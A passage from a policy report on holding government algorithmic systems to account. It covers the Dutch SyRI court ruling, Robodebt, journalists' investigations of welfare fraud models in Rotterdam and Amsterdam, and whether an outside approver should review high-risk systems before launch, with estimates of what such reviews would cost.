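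Civil rights groups sued in 2018, and a large trade union joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but found that the law interfered heavily with people's privacy and didn't have enough safeguards to strike a fair balance. The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the government didn't appeal.

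The state had kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. This secrecy damaged its case. The judges couldn't check the state's claim that SyRI was fairly simple and didn't learn by itself. They also couldn't assess whether the state had dealt with the risk of discrimination, a serious concern because it had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. And people had no practical way to contest a risk report if they didn't know it existed or how the model had produced it.

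The court held SyRI's lack of transparency against the state, which had to justify the intrusion. The claimants could therefore win without proving what was inside a model they had never seen, and the court made no finding that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. Someone appealing a single decision would rarely be in such a strong position. In the *Loomis* case in Wisconsin, the company behind the risk score also kept its method secret, but the court still allowed judges to consider the score as long as they were warned about its limits.

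The state's worry that people will game the model has some merit, since a person who learns that low water use suggests an empty house can leave a tap running. The worry is much weaker for characteristics such as age or family size, which people can't easily change to fool a model. A government could also show the full model to a judge or an independent expert in confidence and publish only the details that are safer to disclose.

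The judgment came six years after the legislation, and only because organisations with money and lawyers spent two years on a case. It also didn't cover other systems, and the tax authority's childcare model, which nobody had challenged in that case, ran for another five months. In 2024 the Dutch parliament adopted a new law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on sharing data between public bodies to fight fraud and organised crime.

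Agencies can also avoid a ruling by conceding. The UK Home Office dropped its visa tool before a hearing, and the Australian government conceded the *Amato* case about Robodebt. The person who sued benefits, and often others do too, but no judge sets out in full what other agencies must change.

### Journalists

Journalists can investigate a system without anyone's permission, whatever risk tier an agency has put it in. CalMatters questioned California's claim that it had no high-risk systems, and the state later listed six. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* obtained the city's welfare fraud model and its training data, and in 2023 they showed how details such as age, sex and language skills affected a person's score. They had more technical access than many auditors get, but the city had already stopped using the model.

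Journalists' access depends heavily on the agency's goodwill and on public records law. Amsterdam cooperated with reporters, but California's employment department wouldn't say whether it was still using its fraud tools. Journalists also tend to choose systems that make a good story, so they are more likely to notice a fraud model that ruins families than a system that underpays thousands of pensioners by a few euros a month.

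### Should an outsider approve systems before launch?

Central approval is the only check in the table that usually comes early and can stop a system. Several proposals would use similar checks more widely. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's technology policy agency called for mandatory independent audits of the highest-risk AI systems (Roll Call, *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, 2024). Ben Green's proposal goes further by requiring an elected body or the public to approve an agency's case for using an algorithm.

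European data protection law already requires an agency to consult the data protection authority before starting a project if its impact assessment finds a high risk to people that the agency can't reduce. The authority normally has eight weeks to respond, can take six more for a complicated case, and can prohibit the project. But the agency's own assessment triggers the consultation, so an agency that underestimates the risk can go ahead without one.

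The work would be manageable if the approver looked only at the most serious uses. Suppose a review takes one specialist 20 working days. Reviewing all 445 of the US government's high-impact uses would take 8,900 working days, or a year's work for about 40 people. Reviewing only the 100 uses that could do the most harm would take about nine people a year. Either team would be small for the federal government, but such specialists are scarce, and a team of 20 would need two years to review all 445 uses.

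Delaying a tool for review also costs money. If a fraud tool would save A$500,000 a month, a three-month review costs A$1.5 million. The Australian government agreed to pay A$587 million in compensation for Robodebt, on top of refunding the debts. If a scheme could go wrong on that scale, the review would be worth its cost with even a one in 390 chance of preventing the disaster. The same review would be a waste of money for a tool that sorts a few hundred letters. A delay can also hurt claimants directly, for instance if the tool would have halved their wait for a payment.

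A greater problem is that an approver may see only what the agency chooses to show. An outside body that saw only the papers given to Australia's cabinet could have approved Robodebt too. The approver should therefore be able to question the lawyers and technical staff directly, see the legal advice and run its own tests.

An approver also cannot learn everything before launch. A sensible outsider might have approved Amsterdam's Smart Check on its laboratory results, before the pilot exposed its faults. For a tool like this, the approver should decide twice, first whether a small pilot is safe enough and then whether the pilot's results justify a full launch.

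A formal approval also has to affect what an agency does. The US Agriculture Department requires an authorisation to operate for every IT system, but MeriTalk reports that the department's inspector general found it had put AI implementation ahead of security controls.

The case for outside approval is strong for systems that can stop a family's income, lead to someone's detention or create debts on a large scale, and weak for most others. Agencies could avoid approval by putting a system in a low risk tier, so a simple question about what the system can do should determine whether approval is required, such as whether its output can delay a payment before a person has looked at the claim. The approver should have a fixed deadline and be able to allow a small trial while it decides. Otherwise it will tend to be too cautious, because people will blame it for approving a harmful system but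 will rarely notice when it delays a good one.
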